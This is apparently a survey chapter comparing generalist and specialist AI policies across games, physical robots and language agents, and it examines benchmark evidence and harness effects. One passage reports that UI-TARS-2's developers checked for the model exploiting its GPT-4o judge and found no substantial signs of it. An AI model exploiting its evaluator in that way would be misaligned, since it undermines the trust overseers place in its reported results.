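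In a third arrangement, nobody demonstrates or states the goal. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes a small model that practised on 395 browser games and was tested on different ones. During RL, it was told only to discover the controls and make progress. Software outside the model read the score and supplied the reward, so the model had to work out from the screen what counted as progress. Success in a new game under these conditions would be better evidence that a model can find a goal than anything NitroGen or SIMA 2 has done. ARC-AGI-3 similarly requires chat models to work out the goal.

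The causal test of Kenton and colleagues distinguishes the designs more clearly. Suppose someone swaps the jump and attack buttons mid-game. NitroGen receives only a single frame and keeps no record of what it pressed, so it cannot connect the unexpected jump with the attack button. With its weights fixed, it will keep pressing the wrong button. SIMA 2 keeps a history of recent frames and its own outputs, so it could detect the swap and adjust, but its memory is short, so it might have to detect the swap again a few minutes later.

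## Generalist and specialist policies on physical robots

NitroGen's testers paused the game while the model computed its next move. Nobody can pause a robot's surroundings, or reload a saved position after the robot drops a glass. Zhu points out that trial and error in the real world is rarely cheap or easy to reset. This is a large part of the appeal of generalists in robotics, because a policy that can learn from the web and from recordings of other tasks and robots may need much less practice on each new task.

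Many recent robot generalists are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction as input and output robot actions.

### Movements written as text

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text, for example to answer a question about a photograph. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) turned two such models into robot controllers by training them to write movements as numbers. Each action consists of eight numbers. The first marks whether the attempt is over, the next three move the robot's hand, three more rotate it, and the last sets the gripper. Each number after the first identifies one of 256 bins, or ranges of values.

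In one example, a person tells the robot "I'm hungry". A version of RT-2 that plans in words writes that it will pick up a chocolate bar, followed by

1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255

The 128 is halfway through its range, so it presumably means almost no movement along the first axis. The 255 puts the gripper at one end of its range. The robot makes this small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model outputs eight more numbers.

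The training is behaviour cloning, since predicting the next token here means predicting what the demonstrator did. Google had collected the demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. Brohan and colleagues mixed them with the web images and text from the models' original training so that the models wouldn't forget what they had learned from that data.

RT-2 was tested in about 6,000 trials, many of them comparing it with RT-1, a much smaller network that learned from the same robot recordings but didn't start from a vision-language model. On familiar instructions, RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time and the two versions of RT-2 91% and 93%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-1 fell to 32%, while both versions of RT-2 reached 62%. Some instructions required knowledge that the robot recordings didn't contain, such as moving a banana near the sum of two plus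 one. On these, RT-1 succeeded 17% of the time and the two versions of RT-2 60% and 40%.

The comparison between RT-2 and RT-1 mainly shows the value of knowledge from the web, since RT-1 also follows hundreds of instructions and isn't a single-task specialist. Results from a smaller version of RT-2 support this reading. In unfamiliar conditions, it averaged 44% when it started from a vision-language model and 9% when it started from random weights.

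Training on web data did not give RT-2 any new movements. It could work out which object to pick up, but it did badly at grasping things by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. When it pushed a pen, the pen rolled off the table. The largest version has 55 billion weights, far too many for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and produced only one to three actions a second.

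### One policy for many laboratories' robots

Robotics laboratories have usually trained policies for their own robots on their own recordings. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, containing more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. They then trained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine robot arms and called the results RT-1-X and RT-2-X.

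The robots have different bodies, whereas the simulated humanoid tasks all shared one. O'Neill and colleagues gave the robots a common format of seven numbers for moving the hand and gripper, but didn't align the directions or units. The same seven numbers could therefore produce quite different movements on two robots, and the policy had to learn what the numbers did on each robot.

The comparison covered 3,600 trials on six robots. On five tasks with small datasets, RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own method on four and lost on one. Its average success rate was 50% higher, which is a relative gain, like going from 40% to 60%. RT-1-X did less well where a laboratory already had plenty of data:

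| Robot and location | Laboratory's own method | RT-1, that robot's data only | RT-1-X | RT-2-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX, Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | Not reported | 92% | 73% | 91% |

RT-1-X lost to the single-robot version of the same network in all three places. According to a caption in the paper, it also lost to the laboratories' own method, but the figures for the WidowX robot show that it won there. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the losses to the limited capacity of RT-1-X, which has only 35 million weights. They write that RT-2-X outperformed RT-1, which overstates the result, because it won in one place, tied in another and finished one point behind in the third. RT-2-X is also more than a thousand times larger than RT-1 and has learned from the web, so even its win at Stanford doesn't show how much other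 robots' data helped.

RT-2-X and RT-2 have the same size and design, so comparing them isolates the effect of training on other robots' data. O'Neill and colleagues tested both on the Google robot, using skills that appeared only in recordings of the WidowX. RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and RT-2-X 75.8%. When they retrained RT-2-X without the main WidowX dataset, its success rate fell to 42.8%, which is good evidence that one robot can learn skills from another's recordings. With unfamiliar objects and rooms, however, the extra robots' data made no real difference (62% for RT-2 and 61% for RT-2-X).

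### A separate module for movement

Writing movements as text becomes impractical when a robot has to move quickly. A two-armed robot may need 14 numbers for each step and 50 steps a second, so one second of movement would take 700 tokens if the model wrote each number as a separate token. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a second network. Their company, Physical Intelligence, added an "action expert" with 300 million weights to a vision-language model with 3 billion. The action expert produces 50 steps of movement at once.

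The action expert uses flow matching. It starts with random numbers in place of the movements and repeatedly adjusts them:

A ← A + δ · v(A, o)

Here A is the whole block of movements, o is the robot's observations and instruction, v is the network's adjustment, and δ is the step size. In training, the network receives recorded movements mixed with random noise and learns which direction leads back to the recording. Suppose the right value for one joint is 0.3 and the random starting value is −0.7. The network should output an adjustment of 1.0 at each step, so with δ = 0.1 the value reaches 0.3 after ten steps.

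Flow matching produces continuous values for all the joints together, and it can handle tasks with several good solutions. If demonstrators sometimes reach around a mug to the left and sometimes to the right, a network that predicted the average movement would hit the mug. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left-hand route and others to the right.

Black and colleagues trained π0 on public data and about 10,000 hours of their own recordings, which covered 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups. They then fine-tuned it for individual tasks and compared it with earlier generalists and with specialists that had learned only the target task. The specialists did better than the earlier generalists, which suggests that broad training had not yet given generalists an advantage on new tasks of this kind. π0 generally beat both, and sometimes did twice as well as the same network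 without the earlier robot training.

These results rest on only ten trials per task. If each trial is either a success or a failure, a policy with a true success rate of 80% has about a one in three chance of scoring seven or lower out of ten. The large gaps between scores in the paper are probably real, but the small ones are weak evidence of a difference between policies.

### Practice on the robot

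A policy trained only on demonstrations is unlikely to become faster or more reliable than the people who gave them. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) added reinforcement learning on real robots. The robot attempts a task, a person records whether it succeeded, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how much longer the task will take, using data from these attempts.

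The predictions show which actions helped. Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take another 40 seconds. If it predicts another 25 ten seconds later, the robot is 5 seconds ahead of the original prediction. If it still predicts 40, the robot has lost 10 seconds. Training labels each action by whether it did better than predicted, and the policy learns from both good and bad actions. When the robot is in use, the software requests actions with the "better" label. This resembles the return labels of the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, except that the robot keeps collecting its own new experience.

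On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. Amin and colleagues started with a generalist but fine-tuned it on each task before the robot practised, so the best results came from models specialised for one job.

### One model in place of the tuned specialists

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tried to put those abilities back into a single model. π0.7 has about 5 billion weights and trains on a mixture of good demonstrations, poor ones, failures and recordings of earlier models. An ordinary policy trained on this mixture tends to imitate the bad attempts as well as the good ones, so Ai and colleagues labelled the recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. At test time, the software gives the model the labels for a fast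 attempt with a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

Without any task-specific training, π0.7 matched specialists that had practised making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and it built more boxes and folded more laundry per hour than they did. This is the strongest result in robotics for replacing specialists with one model, but π0.7's training data included recordings of the specialists' practice. A version trained without any recordings of earlier models did worse on all these tasks. The excluded recordings also included attempts by weaker models, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much the specialists contributed.

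π0.7 does offer something that a collection of specialists doesn't. Ai and colleagues had recordings of a small two-armed robot folding shirts, but none of a larger, heavier robot doing any laundry. π0.7 succeeded at folding a shirt on the larger robot 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, controlling the same robot remotely and folding a shirt with it for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7 also gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms, although the demonstrators on the small robot often tilted the gripper.

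It can also learn longer tasks from spoken coaching, without anyone demonstrating the movements. A person talked the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions. With that model, the robot did the task about as well as it had with a human coach.

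Success rates often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data but are between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues add that with so much training data, it is hard to be sure a task is really new.

### A single demonstration

Google DeepMind, which also built RT-2, presented its Gemini Robotics models in 2025. Digitec, a Swiss retailer, describes them as models that understand and carry out general instructions. In its technical report on the first version, Google DeepMind says the model could learn some short new tasks through further training on as few as 100 demonstrations.

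Generalist AI, a company whose founder helped create RT-2, claims to need even less robot data. Its models learn mainly from recordings of people doing ordinary jobs with handheld grippers fitted with cameras, so collecting this data doesn't require a robot. GEN-1, released in April 2026, learned from over 500,000 hours of these recordings. According to the company, GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on selected simple tasks after about an hour of data from the robot, compared with 64% for its predecessor. The tasks include folding boxes and packing smartphones, according to Digitec.

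GEN-1.5 followed in August. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese press, describes how a person shows the robot a task once, such as opening a zip, in 3 to 12 seconds. The robot then attempts the task from a different starting position, with no change to its weights. The company reports an average success rate of 59% on ten new tasks, rising to 83% after about five minutes of demonstrations and ten updates to the weights.

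Li notes that all these figures are the company's own and that it has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the model. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, is cautiously optimistic about GEN-1.5, but says that success after one demonstration depends on how far the new task is from the training data. If that data includes thousands of zips, one demonstration may only trigger a skill GEN-1.5 already has. Nvidia isn't a neutral observer either, because it has invested in the company (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*).

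GEN-1 also suggests that a robot policy may not always need to start from a vision-language model, as RT-2 did. The company says it trained about 99% of GEN-1's weights from scratch, whereas RT-2 did very badly when trained that way. The amount of data may explain the difference, because half a million hours of people handling objects could replace much of what earlier robot policies had to learn from web data. It is less likely to replace the knowledge needed to follow an instruction such as putting a banana near the sum of two plus one.

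Success rates don't show whether π0.7 or GEN-1.5 is better, because their developers chose different tasks and robots. The most useful comparisons test several policies on the same tasks, preferably without the developer in charge. Open X-Embodiment comes closer to this than the company reports. Laboratories tested its shared policy on their own robots against methods they had built, although many of the people involved also co-wrote the paper. Black and colleagues tested rival models on π0's tasks, but they used their own robots and retrained the rivals themselves for some tests. One rival, OpenVLA, couldn't produce several steps of movement at once, which put it at a disadvantage on robots that need fast control.

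### Does fine-tuning bring the specialist back?

If a company trains one model on many tasks and then fine-tunes a separate copy for each job, it ends up with a collection of specialists again. How much this matters depends on how much data each copy needs.

| Model | What it needs for a new task | Do its weights change? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 5 hours of data for the simplest tasks, 100 or more for the hardest | Yes | Generally better than specialists trained from scratch |
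| π∗0.6 | Demonstrations, then practice on the robot | Yes | Successes per hour more than doubled on some hard tasks |
| π0.7 | An instruction, or coaching for longer tasks | Not in the model that moves the robot | 60–80% on new tasks |
| GEN-1 | About 1 hour of robot data | Yes | 99% on selected simple tasks (company figure) |
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration | No | 59% on ten tasks (company figure) |
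| GEN-1.5 | About 5 minutes of demonstrations | Yes, ten updates | 83% on the same tasks (company figure) |

Teaching a robot 20 simple tasks would take about 100 hours of data at π0's rate of five hours per task, but only 100 minutes at five minutes per task. Either approach might produce 20 sets of weights. In the second case, having separate weights for each task would hardly matter because they would take so little data to produce, as long as the shared model supplied most of the skill.

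If specialist weights are those trained on one task or a narrow family of tasks, a fine-tuned π0 is a mixed case, because most of its training was broad even though its owner may use it only for laundry. A better test would be what else it can still do. If the laundry version can still clear a table when asked, it remains a generalist with one skill improved, but if it no longer can, it has become a specialist. Li reports that ten updates change GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15% overall. The other skills could plausibly survive that, but even a small change can do damage, so someone would have to rerun the old tasks to find out.

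Models that adapt quickly to a task still perform worse than models that have practised it at length. GEN-1.5 fails about four times in ten after one demonstration, which is too often for a factory. For now, there is good reason to specialise a robot that does one job all day, while a home robot given a new task every day would benefit more from a model that can attempt any task.

### What a body adds to the case for agency

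A robot affects the world directly and gets continuous feedback. π0.7 plans 50 steps of movement but carries out only 15 or 25 before planning again, so on most of its robots it corrects its course every third or half of a second. A policy that folds crumpled laundry for hours has to cope with cloth that never lands quite the same way twice. On definitions that require a system to act on its surroundings and respond to the results, such a robot has a stronger claim to being an agent than a chat model that only talks, and probably a stronger one than Gato stacking blocks with memory of only a single moment.

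Neither real consequences nor continuous feedback is enough to show that a system has a goal, though. A factory welding arm that replays a fixed path has real consequences, but it makes the same motions even when no car is there. A car's cruise control has both features, yet few people would credit it with more agency than a thermostat.

Having a body doesn't settle where an agent begins and ends. A robot seems to meet Perrier and Bennett's requirement that an observer can pick an agent out and recognise it later, because it has a visible edge and its location is easy to follow. But RT-2's largest version runs in a data centre, and Brohan and colleagues point out that the same service can control several robots. One could count these robots as one agent with several bodies, or as several agents, each with its own body and stream of observations. The second seems more natural if the robots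 share weights but not memories.

Learning from practice strengthens the case for agency more than having a body does. π∗0.6 learned partly from the results of its own actions, as Butlin's account requires, whereas RT-2 learned only from demonstrations. But people still chose the tasks and recorded which attempts succeeded. In Zhu's formal description of a generalist agent, the agent is likewise given its task, and adding a body changes its observations and actions without giving it a task of its own. A robot can still pursue a goal that people give it, but we need evidence that it is doing so and not just repeating movements that usually go with the instruction.

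Some of the robot trials provide such evidence. In π0.7's training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues asked it to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin, and it followed the instruction much better than earlier models, which tended to revert to the usual arrangement. When an instruction can override a strong habit, it does more than trigger a familiar routine. π0.7 was also trained to move food from the fridge to the microwave, but never the reverse. To move food back to the fridge, it needed help from a second model that generated pictures of what the scene should look like next.

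GEN-1.5's demonstrations are more striking but less controlled. Li describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. Given a banana instead, it swept with the banana. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. One would expect a system with a goal to reach the same result by different means. Fan suggests that the model may instead have learned some of this flexibility by imitation, since the training recordings are full of people fumbling, correcting themselves and carrying on.

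Another of Li's examples could help distinguish these explanations. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot moved the paper before putting the blocks in. Researchers could leave the paper over the bowl and ask the robot to put the blocks somewhere else. If the robot still moves the paper, it has probably learned to clear paper off bowls. If it moves the paper only when the paper is in the way, the goal of getting the blocks into the bowl explains its behaviour better.

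## Chat models acting through software

Motors carry out the movements that a robot policy outputs, but a chat model outputs only text, so a harness has to turn some of that text into events.

### One cycle of a language agent

When someone asks a language agent to find the cheapest train from Leeds to York on Friday, the harness first puts together a text for the model to read. The text contains general instructions, the person's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a required format. One tool might search a timetable, and another might buy a ticket.

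The model continues this text. It may write some reasoning before it writes a call such as search_trains("Leeds", "York", "Friday"). Nothing happens outside the model until the harness recognises the format and runs the search. The harness then adds the results to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes again. If it writes an answer with no call, the harness shows the answer to the person and the cycle ends.

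A policy trained to play Breakout goes through the same steps as the language agent. It observes a stack of four screens, while the language agent observes everything in its context, including its own earlier words. The language agent reads its task at the start, whereas the Breakout policy's task is fixed in its weights. The game carries out the policy's button presses, much as the harness carries out the model's calls.

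The main difference is that every output of the Breakout policy is a legal move, while a chat model can write anything, and only some of it has any effect. *GameWorld* (2026), a test of chat models as game players, describes a model that wrote that an obstacle was coming from the left, so it should move left first. The model made no tool call, so the harness had no move to carry out. Strong models rarely make this mistake, and GPT-5.2 made essentially none.

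The two loops are similar enough that one piece of software can serve both. The games in *GlyphBench* (2026) follow the usual convention for RL environments, in which each action returns a new observation and a reward. An adapter presents the same games to a language model as a multi-turn conversation. The model loses a turn if its reply isn't a valid action.

### Early language agents

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of the language model GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. It could search, follow links and quote passages. People first answered questions in the same browser, and the model learned by behaviour cloning to predict their commands. OpenAI also trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers and kept the one that the second model rated highest. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred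 its answers to those written by the people who had demonstrated the task.

ReAct, a 2022 method by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, prompted a large language model to alternate short pieces of reasoning with actions. The prompt contained one or two worked examples of this pattern, and the model's weights were not changed. On a set of household tasks played in text, the best prompt succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 37% for a specialist trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of task. The language model was far larger, so the comparison isn't even, but it was an early sign that a broad model with a good prompt could beat a policy trained for the job.

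In 2023, Voyager used GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing programs. When a program worked, the harness saved it for the model to reuse, so Voyager got better at the game without any change to GPT-4's weights. Instead of pressing keys, its programs called a software library, Mineflayer, which already contained routines for walking to a place or digging up a block.

Luo and colleagues describe a much more capable successor. In 2026, four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon started in a random world on the Easy setting, wrote 2,783 programs for the same library, and defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss, after about 27 hours. This was a single run, and it is weak evidence about whether the model could have done the same with a keyboard and mouse.

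### Reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tool use

Prompting can only draw on what a model can already do, and behaviour cloning is limited by its demonstrations. Developers now also train language models by RL on complete attempts at a task, which can include dozens of tool calls. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a model trained this way to browse the web, operate other software and play games. Its rewards rose during training in all three areas.

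Software can easily check whether a player has finished a level, but not whether a model has answered a question well by browsing. ByteDance therefore had GPT-4o judge the browsing attempts, and it sometimes approved failed ones. ByteDance argues that the correct steps in those attempts were still worth rewarding and outweighed the mistakes. It also found no substantial signs that the model was exploiting the judge, though this is only moderately reassuring because the developers did the inspection themselves.

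Search-R1, which Bowen Jin and colleagues published in 2025, is a simple example of how a reward changes a model's behaviour. It trains a language model to answer questions with a search engine. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Leaving out some safeguards that keep each update small, one version of the training reduces

L = − (1/M) · Σ m(l) · A · log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_l₋₁)

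Here s_l is the token at position l, and p is the probability the model gave it. The advantage A measures how much better this attempt went than other attempts at the same question. The mask m(l) is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens from the search engine, and M is the number of tokens the model wrote.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question and gets two right. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so A is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 for a correct attempt and −1 for a wrong one. One correct attempt consists of an 8-token search query, 300 tokens of search results and a 12-token answer. Training makes the 20 tokens of the query and answer more likely. In a wrong attempt, it makes the model's tokens less likely.

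The search results still affect what the model learns, because it reads them before writing its answer and p depends on everything that came before. Training therefore teaches the model what to write after results of a certain kind. Without the mask, 300 of the 320 terms in the sum would come from web page text the model didn't write, and training would reward it for assigning high probability to that text. Jin and colleagues found that masking search results made training more stable and the answers more accurate.

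Every token the model itself generates in an attempt gets the same credit, so a useless query is rewarded as much as a correct answer the model could have produced without it. Over many attempts, though, useful queries appear more often in the successful ones, so they receive more credit on average.

Gato's training used almost the same mask. If we set A to 1 and replace the model's attempts with an expert's, the formula reduces to behaviour cloning.

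### Is it still a chat model?

"A chat model that emits actions" aptly describes a model trained only to converse and then given a list of tools in its prompt. In training, it saw descriptions of actions and their results, but it never made tool calls whose results it could learn from.

After a lot of reinforcement learning on tool use, the description is less accurate. The training objective then depends on whether the model fixed the file or answered the question, which is what matters on Butlin's account of agency. The loop also becomes part of the training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company's models learn to write private reasoning before each reply or tool call, and that this reasoning stays in the history. When the history gets too long, a summary replaces it.

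"Chat model" is still a reasonable name for a model trained to act through software, since it began as a chat model and people usually use it through chat. But it may be more accurate to call it a policy whose actions include talking. How well that description fits depends on how much of the model's training consisted of acting, a figure companies rarely publish.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, each observation is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A score of 100% means the system completed every level at least as efficiently as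 that human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's private reasoning between moves and summarised long conversations.

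The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting, so it is better to compare the results row by row.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra generally did better when it reasoned more, although it did worse with a little reasoning than with none. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, and even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored far higher than its best result under the Standard harness. If turning reasoning off really leaves no private reasoning to keep, much of the adapter's benefit must come from keeping a better record of the game.

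OpenAI had noticed a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it kept working out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

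Zeng and colleagues went further with Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report that GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% on the public games without changing its weights. ARC Prize has not verified this, and the score is somewhat inflated because they reran any game that scored below 80 with the model's strongest reasoning setting and kept the better result. But the reruns are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 13.3%.

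OpenAI concludes that benchmarks measure software choices as well as the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any company's special features makes comparisons fair. It wants to know how models differ when the software is the same. Both aims are reasonable, but a shared set-up isn't perfectly neutral. If a model could always keep its reasoning during training, losing it may handicap that model more than one that learned to rely on written notes.

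The choice of harness matters when comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% on the unpublished games with Sol's 7.8%. Sol got its score under the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% under that harness, which is still a large improvement.

Several newer models now score at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The list gives one score per entry and doesn't name the harness. It shows 99.95% for GPT-6, which can't be a Standard score if Astra's best was 62.7%, so the scores may not be comparable. Smaller models still do very badly. Inkling 2 Small, added on 5 November, scored 2.55%.

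### Supplying skills as well as memory

ARC Prize's two harnesses give the model no guidance on how to play, but some other harnesses do. Luo and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Cupiał and colleagues in NetHack, a dungeon game with many rules and randomly generated levels. The model could choose either single moves or ready-made skills from a library written in code.

With the skill library, models not trained on the game got nearly three times as far, and the computing cost per game fell by 86%. A model that could use both skills and single moves kept much of this advantage and could do things that no skill covered. Models that used skills also learned faster under reinforcement learning.

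The result shows that a harness can add a great deal of competence, but some of that competence comes from the people who wrote the skills. When the model chooses a skill, prewritten code determines the individual moves. A high score with such a library is good evidence that the model can decide what to do next in NetHack. It is weaker evidence that the model could play the game unaided, and almost no evidence of how it would do in a game for which nobody has written skills.

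### When the game keeps running

ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based, so a model can spend any amount of time on each move. Policies trained to play games have an advantage in real-time games because they usually respond quickly.

Gamer, a 2026 model with 8 billion weights, acts through a keyboard and mouse throughout its training and testing. According to Luo and colleagues, it first trained on about 2,400 hours of play from public collections and from Honkai: Star Rail, a role-playing game. It then trained on about 1,000 hours of annotated play in that game, and finally by reinforcement learning, with rewards that could be verified in the game. Its developers kept two side quests out of training to test it. Between the first stage and the last, its success rate at verified milestones rose from 34.4% to 80.0% on one quest and from 47.9% to 83.6% on the other.

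Gamer's developers also compared the model from the first stage, before any RL, with GPT-5.6 Sol on four public game benchmarks. When the games paused for each decision, Sol did much better. When the games kept running, the order reversed. Other tests show similar falls for chat models:

| System and test | Game waits | Game keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, four game benchmarks | 52.1 | 17.6 |
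| Gamer after its first stage, same benchmarks | 33.9 | 29.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, Realtime-Bench | 70.0% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Realtime-Bench | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gym-Anything-RT | 66.0% | 9.0% |

The first column shows scores on non-real-time versions of the same 100 minigames in *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026). The scores for Sol and Gamer in that column are calculated from the reported drops of 34.5 points for Sol and 4.4 for Gamer.

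*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal on a benchmark called RealtimeBench, though the benchmark doesn't test training for play. It compares GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev, a fast model that scores a list of preset choices, on six types of game, including Snake and Tetris, with each situation described in text. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response and Jev about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol won in five of the six types when the games were paused, but when they kept running, Jev's speed gave it the advantage, and it averaged 13.51 out of 100 to GPT-6.1 Sol's 1.51.

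Speed alone isn't enough for a model to play well, though. None of the models in that comparison averaged more than 16.62. Even a response time of 0.8 seconds was sometimes too slow in Snake, where the snake moves every two-thirds of a second. *GameWorld* also found that a small, fast model and a larger, slower one both rarely succeeded when the game kept running.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of slow computers and slow decisions in *Realtime-Bench*, a different benchmark despite its name. In one version, every 64 tokens a model wrote counted as one second, so a model that wrote 640 tokens before acting would act ten seconds late, however fast its hardware. Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash 34%. Both did better than they had with real delays, but less than half as well as when the environment waited for them. Faster computers would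 therefore help only partly, because the models also fail to fit their thinking to the time available.

The 50 tasks in *Realtime-Bench* include both games and websites. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best model 31.7%. On the websites, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people only 7.3%, perhaps because people needed longer to read unfamiliar instructions. Broad knowledge of how things work can therefore matter more than quick reactions, even under time pressure.

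A slow model can also help a fast one before the game starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures, try out corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev, which then played on its own. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no change to its weights. Practice by both models seems to have mattered. After one round, the full method averaged 19.35, but versions without practice by GPT-6.1 Sol, by Jev or by both averaged between about 13 and 14.

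### The same harness with different weights

Gamer's lead in running games could come from its small size, which makes it fast, or from its training on games. Comparing models of the same size in the same harness would measure the effect of the training more fairly.

*Game2Player* (2026) compares two models of 4 billion weights, one of which had trained on recordings of play in other games. The harness gave both the same instructions. In the platform game Give Up, which neither had practised, the model trained on recordings got 92.5% of the way through and the other got 12.3%. The distance the character jumps depends on how long the player holds a key. Both models could specify how long to hold it, but the trained one did so in 47% of its presses and the other in only 1%.

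In another of the games, which is similar to Breakout, the player steers a ball with the arrow keys to destroy 40 bricks. The untrained model alternated between left and right and destroyed two. The trained model waited on 29 steps to follow the ball and destroyed 39.

These are selected examples, but Luo and colleagues also report a broader result. Training a model with 9 billion weights on 307 hours of play raised its average progress on *GameWorld* from 30.0% to 53.1%. The model's size didn't change, so speed can't easily explain the gain.

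*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* compares models of different sizes under the same harness while the game keeps running. A 2-billion-parameter model trained by RL on other games made more progress than a 27-billion-parameter model in platform games (21.4% compared with 10.7%), running games and simulations, but did worse on puzzles that require a lot of search. Practice seems to help most with timing and control, while the larger model keeps its advantage in games that require reasoning.

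### Is the agent the model or the whole system?

Weights on a disk don't act, so in one obvious sense the agent has to be the model plus its harness. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a system of models, tools and people can have a kind of agency that its parts lack. Their definition of agency, which builds on that of Kenton and colleagues, requires a system to produce actions towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They think a language model by itself is weak on the second condition, because it has learned only which responses tend to go with which prompts.

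Astra's play gives their argument some support. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. Part of what the system had learned about its actions was therefore stored in files, outside the weights.

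The causal test of agency supports the same conclusion. If two buttons swap functions halfway through a game, a model with fixed weights can adapt only if the harness keeps a record of its earlier moves. Whether the model passes the test therefore can't be judged from its weights alone.

Someone could reply that the model still makes the decisions, just as a forgetful person who uses a notebook to find a museum is still the one who wants to go there. Under the same Standard harness, which contained no information about the games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. *Game2Player* also supports this reply, since the untrained model had every option that the trained one used.

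This reply seems right about where the decisions come from in those experiments, but it doesn't show that the harness lies outside the agent. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if the person relies on it constantly and trusts what is written in it. Even if they were wrong about people, their argument fits Astra fairly well, since Astra's score was nearly perfect with the record that the harness kept and only moderate without it.

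The reply is also weaker when the harness makes some of the decisions. In NetHack, ready-made code chose many of the individual moves. Schema prescribes a whole method of investigation, although the model has to carry it out. For most purposes it makes sense to call the model and harness together the agent, as people do with AlphaGo's networks and search, and then ask how much of its competence comes from each part. Researchers can find out by changing the model and the harness separately, as long as they also check whether the harness contains anything written specifically for the task being tested.

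That check also matters for generality. A broad model with a library of NetHack skills is a specialist to the extent that it relies on them, and its success at NetHack won't carry over to Tetris. But a harness that only keeps records can be used for any game.

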